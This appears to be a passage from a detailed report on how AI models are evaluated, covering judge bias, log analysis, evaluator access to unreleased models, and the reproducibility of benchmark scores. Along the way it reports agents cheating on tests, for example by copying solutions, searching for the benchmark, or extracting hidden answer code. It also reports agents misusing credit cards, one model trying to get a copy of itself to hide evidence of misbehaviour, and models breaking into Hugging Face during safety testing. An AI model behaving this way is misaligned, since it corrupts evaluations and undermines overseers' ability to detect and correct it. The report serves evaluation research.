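where q is the quality of the work as human graders see it, g is how generous the judge is to everyone, and b is an extra amount that applies only when the judge grades its own work. Suppose human graders give models A and B 60 points each, while A, acting as judge, gives itself 75 and B 65. Then g is 5 and b is 10. A plain agreement rate would show that the judge and the people differ, but it wouldn't show that two-thirds of A's extra 15 points came from favouring itself. The regression can include other suspected influences, such as the length of an answer, and it gives a margin of error for each.

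Evaluators can use these estimates to correct a judge's marks, so people need to grade only a sample. But the correction is accurate only if the sample represents the work being graded. A value of g estimated on the four older models in the Remote Labor Index, for example, would have been close to zero, which would have been badly wrong for GPT-5.5.

The dispute over GDPval-AA is about how far to trust a model's grading. OpenAI's original GDPval tests models on tasks from a wide range of mostly digital jobs, and experts from those fields compare the results with human work. One task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, is to write a formal report to a police chief on buying new rifles. GDPval-AA, run by Artificial Analysis, uses the same tasks but has a model grade the results.

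OpenAI had tried an automatic grader itself. According to the Center for AI Safety, the grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI called it "not a full substitute for industry expert graders". METR suspects that GDPval-AA scores, like SWE-bench Verified scores, would mislead anyone who read them as a measure of usefulness at work.

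The 5-point gap may understate the drawback of the cheaper grading, because experts may disagree with each other in a different way than the judge disagrees with them. If one expert is strict and another lenient, their errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a single judge that favors long, confident reports makes the same error every time. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. GDPval-AA is probably better evidence about which of two models is ahead than about how close either one is to a professional.

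### Reading the transcripts

A grader who sees only the finished work, whether a person or a model, can still give credit for the wrong thing. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes passed the tests because it found the human programmer's solution on GitHub, where the projects are hosted. Nothing was wrong with the code. METR noticed the problem while reviewing the work by hand and excluded those runs. It then checked every other run on the same tasks and found a few more.

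Kapoor and colleagues used language models to help examine the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found similar behaviour. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, which inflates a score. Others had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. This may not change the score, since a program that checks only whether the booking went through would count the task as a success, even though no airline would want to use the agent.

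Broken test environments can lower scores, as faulty hosts did for GLM-4.6. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch went wrong in much the same way. Human evaluators who look only at the final percentages could misjudge a model as a result.

This work is usually called *log analysis*. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for it in its title, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives evaluators a procedure.

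The main obstacle to human review is the amount of text. The leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly 2 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 60 years of full-time work to read them. Much of the text is repetition, but reading even a tenth of it would take one person about six years.

Searches like METR's, which pick out suspicious runs for people to read, mostly find the kinds of cheating that someone thought to look for. To find other kinds, people also need to read some unflagged runs, including ordinary successes. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, so other researchers can look for problems the team missed.

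## What access do outside evaluators get?

Anyone who pays for a released model can test it and save the logs. An outsider needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or to find out how the developer uses its own models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR model evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

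### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the standard argument for giving evaluators more access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its internal activity and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and uses the model.

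In practice, developers offer more specific kinds of access.

| Access | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Public interface | How well does the released product do a given task? |
| Early access before release | Should the developer fix something before the public gets the model? |
| Version without safety filters | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model cheat, or realise that it was in a test? |
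| Internal documents and staff | Does the evidence support the developer's safety claims? |
| Model weights | Could an expert attacker, or further training, bring out hidden behaviour? |

An evaluator with early access or an unfiltered version may still see only the model's outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes rare failures easy to miss, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in 100,000, an evaluator who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A hidden trigger phrase would be even harder to find.

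Black-box access also prevents an evaluator from studying the parts of a system separately. When a product refuses to help with a cyberattack, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The evaluator can find out which by testing the model without the filter.

With the weights, an evaluator can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for prompts that break the safeguards. The evaluator can also train the model further, which can reveal abilities it has but doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues say an evaluator can do nearly all of this without a copy of the weights if the developer runs the evaluator's programs on its own machines. Even full white-box access doesn't reveal what data the model was trained on, which an evaluator may need to know to check for contamination.

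*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that such testing shows how a system actually behaves, works on any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers mostly agree, since both treat black-box access as useful and consider when evaluators need more. Evaluators can measure a time horizon through an API, but they need much more access to rule out a hidden behaviour.

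### The test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. METR now gets considerably more. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had API access to the final model and to a version without safety filters (METR, 2026). It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about risk.

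METR still could not get a reliable time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

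METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. But if a future model showed less misbehaviour, METR would want to know whether it had become safer or just better at hiding it. METR says a traditional test before release can't settle that question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

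### Days instead of weeks

A month later, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers said they were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. It also reported that testers often have to share a single API connection with a usage limit, so they can't finish large evaluations in time. The article did not say how many testers had complained or which developers they meant.

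A full METR measurement takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator with five days has to leave something out, such as repeated attempts, long tasks or checks for cheating.

A shared connection can be just as restrictive. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens. If the connection allowed 2 million tokens a minute (an invented figure), one evaluator would need about six days to use that many. Four evaluators sharing it equally and running the same test would each need almost 25 days. Many attempts would finish early, but those at the hardest tasks are the most likely to use all 50 million tokens. More money or staff would not help, because the developer sets the limit.

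A low score from a short test may therefore reflect the evaluator's access more than the model itself. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know what access an evaluator had to the model when interpreting its results.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited connections because they depend on the developers' goodwill. Companies give access voluntarily, Chan said, so "you have to stay on their good side." There are also less troubling explanations, such as scarce computing capacity and competition that pushes developers to release a model soon after they finish it. But a right to access would at least let evaluators demand more time.

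### Testing during training

Even a long testing period before release would come too late to prevent some harms. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research and one of Casper's co-authors, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad goals could do damage during training or the developer's own tests. He concludes that third parties should start testing while the model is still being trained.

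OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, which supports Hobbhahn's argument. METR had made a similar argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Developers also use new models internally before anyone outside can test them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released any of them by early November.

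For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. This went beyond the usual testing before release, but it was a one-month pilot, not continuous testing during training.

Starting earlier would also give evaluators time to fix their software before the final version arrives. But a model still in training keeps changing, so evaluators would have to repeat their tests, and each round costs money. Early testing can also be dangerous if the test environment isn't secure. Chan thinks earlier testing, stronger isolation and monitoring would help, but says it is hard to build a secure environment for a model much smarter than its builders.

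### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The deepest outside look at a frontier developer so far is probably METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

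METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain.

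Some of this would have been hard to see from outside. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Based on public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

Inside information can also be poor evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because the employees had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work.

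METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The agreement also let METR state whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially valuable and that publishing them would have made the risks worse by showing other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

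The second reason is serious, because a full account of what speeds up AI research would also be instructions for doing so. But withholding it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing anything secret. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report.

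METR used its access to compare the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What governments can see

Governments also rely largely on voluntary access. Britain's AISI tests models before release under agreements with their developers. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

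In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would be enough for two to four measurements of the kind METR makes, if the government got the full period and could run as many tests as it wanted.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that it comes close to one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. No non-profit evaluator can force a company to do that. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the framework works because, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about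 it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but describes this only in broad terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). According to a summary from AISI, the network's French member institute advises evaluators with limited time and access to first work out which decision their results should inform.

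### Who controls the findings

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

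On 15 October Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

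Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators, who would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

These terms are separate from the agreement behind METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public, so future reports may contain more evidence. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. One weakness of the comparison is that banks don't choose their inspectors.

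Developers have reasonable grounds for some limits. They worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors, so negotiators have discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, which is presumably why METR has asked for private interviews. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would also make it harder to staff evaluations, because few people are qualified to do them.

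Outside access also raises security concerns. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but an unfiltered model would be a more valuable target. Casper and colleagues recommend secure research sites, interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's machines, and legal safeguards like those that already apply to auditors in other industries. Canada's AI safety institute recommends publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could be misused, such as working methods of bypassing safeguards.

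The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims and add independence and expertise. But it recommends them "where appropriate", which gives developers wide discretion to decide when they need one.

Access on the developer's terms can influence a report even when nobody censors it. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by their findings. They also acknowledged considering the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents.

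In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can be critical and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before. METR is unusually well placed to be critical, since it takes no payment from developers and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. A small company that depends on evaluation contracts might be more cautious.

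More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Legal protection matters especially to testers who have no agreement with the developer. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but a safety tester may need to make such attempts and could lose their account or face a lawsuit for doing so.

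*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. It is hard to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, so the paper suggests that independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies. The promise would make it safer for researchers to test released products, but it would not give them access to unreleased models.

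## Can published scores be reproduced today?

Outsiders can test a public model without the developer's help, but to check a published score they need to know how the developer ran the test. On question-and-answer benchmarks, they can often get close to the published score without those details, as Epoch AI did with most developers' GPQA scores. Matching a score is much harder on agent benchmarks and with open models that many companies host, because an unrecorded detail can change the score by 10 points or more.

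### How much the setup changes a score

The wording of the prompt matters less than it once did. Epoch AI compared four public harnesses, which use quite different instructions for GPQA Diamond. EleutherAI's includes an instruction to think step by step, two others specify the format of the answer's last line, and the one OpenAI published with gpt-oss only requests a letter. Yet gpt-oss's score varied no more between prompts than between repeats of the same test. The wording probably has so little effect because models like gpt-oss reason at length before they answer, with or without an instruction to do so.

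Results from older models depended much more on the harness. In 2023, Meta's open model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on the general-knowledge test MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another. Hugging Face's public leaderboard showed the lower score, and users wondered why it was so far below the one in LLaMA's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to how each harness turns a model's output into an answer.

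A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The original MMLU code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's answer. Stanford's HELM used the most probable token overall, so a model got no credit if that token was some other word. The harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, calculated the probability of each complete answer, including its text, and chose the most probable one.

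| Model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by 6.6 points when scored with HELM, but lost to it by 3.9 points when scored with EleutherAI's harness. GPT-NeoX did no better than random guessing (25%) with HELM or the benchmark's original code, but clearly better with EleutherAI's harness. Volunteers soon changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running its whole leaderboard.

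Sometimes two evaluators get the same result and report different numbers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is

perplexity = e^(L/N)

where L is the total prediction error over the text and N is the text's length. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, show that some software counts the length in tokens and some in words. For the model Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.5 by tokens and 8.8 by words. For another model, OPT-6.7B, the figures are 10.9 and 12.3. Someone who compared Llama's figure by words with OPT's figure by tokens would think the two models were much closer than they are.

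On agent benchmarks, the scaffold affects scores more than anything else the evaluator chooses, especially for weaker models. Epoch found a 15-point difference between scaffolds for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. The record score on that benchmark rose by less than half as much in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it.

The scaffold can also determine which model scores higher. On the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard results that Batzner and colleagues collected. With Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored 42% and Opus 4.5 scored 78%. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, which could be chance, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more.

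Epoch considers a single standard scaffold good enough for comparing models. To measure the most a model can do, an evaluator has to use a leading product such as Claude Code. The two approaches can give very different scores for the same model, so a score means little unless the report names the scaffold.

Scores also depend on the computer the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration can move coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. An agent on its way to a correct solution can fail because the machine runs out of memory or time. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to reduce this problem in version 4.0 of their test of command-line work. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then chose limits high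 enough not to affect the score. Agents now time out less often than in version 3.0. The new version also repairs some tasks and removes others that were saturated, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

### When the host changes the score

The largest differences Epoch measured came from the companies that host open models. Epoch tried 15 hosts for GLM-4.6, and scores from Together and Fireworks were about twice as high as those from Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder.

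Much of that gap probably comes from failed requests, which Epoch marked as wrong answers after up to three retries. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. A model that can answer 80% of the questions scores 40% if half of its replies go missing. Epoch normally makes sure that no request errors remain in the scores on its public benchmarking page, so a gap this large would be less likely there.

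Other faults are harder to notice because the model still answers. Some hosts applied a lower token limit than they advertised, which cut off long replies. When Epoch ran gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary called OpenRouter, the setting that controls how much the model reasons didn't reach Amazon, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Fireworks was among the best hosts for GLM-4.6 when Epoch connected to it directly, but produced many errors through OpenRouter. A report that names only the host could therefore omit the cause of a bad score.

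The format of the requests can also change a model's score. Most hosts accept a format that OpenAI designed, so evaluators don't have to write separate software for each model, but this format doesn't support every model's features. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer format. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common format on the customer-service test TAU-bench.

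Hosts had noticeably more trouble with the new model GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. They usually fix such bugs over time, but independent evaluators want to publish soon after a release, when the bugs are most common. The developer's own service would be a natural reference, but evaluators with private tasks may not want to use it because its data security guarantees are often weaker.

### Running an old test again

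A score can change even when the second evaluator tries to follow the first one's procedure exactly. Batzner and colleagues reran three small open models with published HELM results (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 of HELM's benchmarks, for 42 combinations of model and benchmark. They matched the questions by text instead of number and compared the old and new scores on each one.

They could make the comparison for 39 of the 42. The other three were on Entity-Matching, a benchmark that uses pairs of product listings. The old and new runs each had 1,000 examples with the same ID numbers, but no example was the same in both runs.

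HELM selects these examples from a table at random, using a fixed seed (a starting number for the random choices) so that everyone should get the same ones. But a newer version of pandas, a common data-processing package, ordered the table's rows differently, so the same random choices picked different products. The researchers confirmed this by running HELM with the old version, which produced the official examples, and with the new version, which produced theirs. An evaluator who matched the examples by number would have compared answers to different questions without knowing it.

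The biggest disagreement among the other combinations was on a test of reasoning from written facts and rules. Pythia's official score was zero because all its recorded answers were empty. HELM's settings cut off each reply at the first line break, and Pythia's replies began with one. The official run seems to have gone through an outside host. In the new run, which used different software on the researchers' side, the model returned real text and scored low, but above zero.

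On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched for all three models. HELM runs this test at a temperature of 1, so the answers are partly random. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs give the same result with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because both runs are right or both are wrong. If p were 4% on every question, the runs would agree 92% of the time. The observed disagreement is therefore about what chance would produce for a model that rarely knows the answer. It needn't change the overall score much, since some questions go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. In this case there was also a mismatch in the records. The settings called for five replies per question, but the official files contain only one, so the new runs had more chances to be right.

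A few smaller differences remained, mostly in Pythia's answers. Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether these differences came from the model file, the numerical precision or the software that ran the model.

The experiment used small models from 2023 answering single questions, so it is weak evidence of how well anyone could repeat a test of a frontier agent. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because Stanford had published the prompts, settings, answers and individual scores, and anyone can still download the models. Without those records, the researchers might have seen unexplained differences in the averages, but they would not have found that one benchmark had used different examples and another had lost the answers. Epoch AI publishes similar records for its own tests, including the prompt, reply and score for each question and the code that ran the test.

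### What published results leave out

Most published scores come with much less detail. The re-run was part of a project that collects evaluation results from leaderboards, papers and test logs. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Of these results, 98% either omitted the platform the evaluator used to access the model or marked it as unknown.

That figure depends partly on where the results came from. About 71% came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers have no standard format for such details. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the collection's 31 reporting formats equally, on average 27% of results included the platform, 23% the temperature and 23% the token limit. These shares are higher but still low, given how much the platform hosting an open model can affect its score.

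In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues used the same project's data for a broader audit. They combined the data with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and looked for what an outsider would need to understand a score or repeat the test.

| What they measured | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results lacking at least one basic setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Documentation present for the median benchmark | 10.7% of 28 fields |
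| Model-benchmark pairs with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Comparable groups of results in which organisations differed by more than 5% | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

The basic settings for an ordinary benchmark are the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may write. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of results and the token limit from 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues also checked whether results reported the harness, the agent's plan and limits on the run. None reported the plan or the limits.

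Developers' own reports had the least detail. The database had both a developer's result and a third party's result for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The third-party results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' results included none.

Even for a well-known model, some settings are usually missing. The database has 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations, and 202 of them lack at least one basic setting. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Without the settings, a reader can't tell which score is closest to what the model can do.

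### How far to trust these figures

Reuel and colleagues could count only what the database contained, which is the audit's main weakness. If a developer states the temperature in a footnote on page 40 of a PDF, the database may include the score but not the temperature. When results come from the log of a common harness, software can copy the settings along with the score. This difference could explain some of the gap between first-party and third-party results. The first-party figure of exactly zero makes that more plausible, because it would be surprising if no developer had published a single temperature or token limit for any of the 180 pairs.

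Reuel and colleagues reply that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is fair for those sources. Readers who compare models on a leaderboard will not see the settings there, even if a PDF somewhere contains them. But finding out how much developers disclose would require sampling the scores and reading the original documents.

Missing details are a problem in some first-party reports. For example, Epoch could neither match nor explain Anthropic's GPQA score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

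The finding about documentation is weaker. The median of 10.7% means that three of the 28 fields were filled in. Reuel and colleagues took most of the descriptive fields from cards that a language model writes from a benchmark's paper and other published material, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a card. Among the benchmarks that organisations had run on GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The median benchmark had no card, but its own paper might still describe it in detail. Two of the 28 fields were also empty for every benchmark. One of them was a link to a plan registered before the test, which few evaluators write.

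The test for basic settings is too easy to pass, because a result on an ordinary benchmark needs only a temperature and a token limit, and nobody could repeat the evaluation with just those two numbers. They would also need the prompt, the exact version of the model and the method of scoring, which caused LLaMA 65B's two scores. For an open model, they would need the host as well. The test is also too strict, because hosts differ in which settings they let users choose, so an evaluator may have had no temperature to report. In Epoch's trials, the temperature and prompt made no clear difference to gpt-oss's scores. A missing temperature is therefore more a sign of incomplete reporting than a likely cause of a wrong score. A missing token limit matters more, because a low limit can cut off an answer that the model would have finished.

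Only one party has reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, but this figure overstates the problem. The database covers 5,816 models, and few people have a reason to retest an obscure model on an obscure benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 41% of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations. Agent benchmarks are more of a concern, because setup affects agent results most and about 15% of those results came only from the developer, compared with less than 1% for safety benchmarks.

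Reuel and colleagues found that organisations disagreed in 51.9% of the groups. They counted a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores were more than 5% of the scale apart, or 5 points on a percentage scale. They ignored sampling variation, so some of the differences could be chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points.

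If two organisations each run the benchmark once, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). The scores would then differ by more than 5 points by chance about once in 50 times, or about once in 13 if each score's standard deviation were 2 points. Chance would matter more on a benchmark with fewer questions, or when more than two organisations reported a score. It could explain some of the 94 disagreements, but almost certainly not most of them.

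Some of the disagreements may instead come from comparing results for different models, benchmarks or scoring rules. Organisations use different names for the same model or benchmark, so Reuel and colleagues wrote software to match them. When they checked samples of its output by hand, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of scoring rules and 77.4% of benchmarks. In one of their examples, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two may have tested different ones.

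The share of disagreements also depends heavily on which results are counted. Of the roughly 900 pairs with results from several parties, only 7.2%, or about 65, differed by more than the threshold. The 51.9% figure is higher because it covers only the 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model with the same metric. It is the more relevant figure, since most of the 900 pairs presumably had no two scores that could be compared directly. But 181 groups is a small sample, and people choose which results to repeat. If they tend to repeat surprising ones, disagreements will be more common in the sample than elsewhere.

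Scores on MMLU-Pro disagreed much less. Of the 166 models with results from several organisations, only six had scores that differed by more than the threshold. Some of that agreement could be due to websites copying scores instead of rerunning the test. Still, it fits with Epoch's finding that developers' GPQA scores can mostly be reproduced. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are both question-and-answer tests with a fixed answer key, so evaluators make fewer choices that affect the result than they do on an agent benchmark.

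### The operating system built by Google's agents

Some of the most impressive claims about AI come from single projects rather than benchmarks. A developer gives agents one large task and describes what happened. In May, Google (2026) announced that a team of agents running on its Gemini 3.5 Flash model had built a working operating system. Google said the agents had worked from a single prompt, without human guidance or corrections. The system was basic, but it could run a version of the video game Doom. The project used 93 subagents and 15,314 model calls, and would have cost $916.92 at Google's customer prices.

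Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that outsiders can't check Google's claim. Google published a short video of the work in progress but not the prompt, the code or the logs. It didn't define what counted as human help or say how many attempts the agents needed. If they succeeded on the twentieth attempt, for example, and each attempt cost $916, the total would have been more than $18,000.

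Copying is another possible explanation. Basic operating systems are a common project for computer science students, and many are available online. Google itself raised this possibility but did not report comparing the agents' code with existing systems. It also disclosed that the agents had cheated in an earlier run by reading conversations from previous attempts, which the team had forgotten to delete. Google then added safeguards, including an agent that checks the others' code for signs of cheating, and started again. With the code and logs, outsiders could look for copying and judge whether the safeguards had worked.

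Rabanser and colleagues also call the phrase "single prompt" misleading, because Google says later in its post that the prompts ran to many thousands of lines. Google's wording suggests that these were general instructions for the team of agents, not the request to build an operating system. If so, "single prompt" is a fairer description than the critics allow. But the result then depends on those instructions as well as on the model, and nobody outside Google can tell whether it tuned them for this task.

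Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for disclosing the cost and the number of tokens, about 2.6 billion, because many similar demonstrations leave these out. They also accept the project as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for a long time without getting stuck. They think it would be nearly impossible to evaluate such work with a benchmark, partly because of the cost, so they want independent evaluators to run large projects of their own.

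An outsider could try something similar to Google's experiment. Google offers what it calls the same team of agents to subscribers who pay $200 a month, though it warns that one or two jobs can use up a week's allowance. A success would show that the agents can build an operating system, but a failure would prove much less, because the outsider would not know how Google worded its request or how often its agents failed.

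## How many questions and runs does a claim of progress need?

Even if a developer publishes its prompts, settings and answers, and an outsider repeats the test and gets the same score, the score could be too uncertain to support the developer's claims. A benchmark contains only a small sample of the questions its writers could have asked, and a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

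The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Showing that one model beats another takes less evidence than showing that progress is speeding up. To show that a model can't do something, an evaluator has to rule out rare successes, which an average score can hide.

### The margin of error on one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The aim is to estimate the score a model would get on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far the benchmark score typically falls from that value by chance. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

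SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

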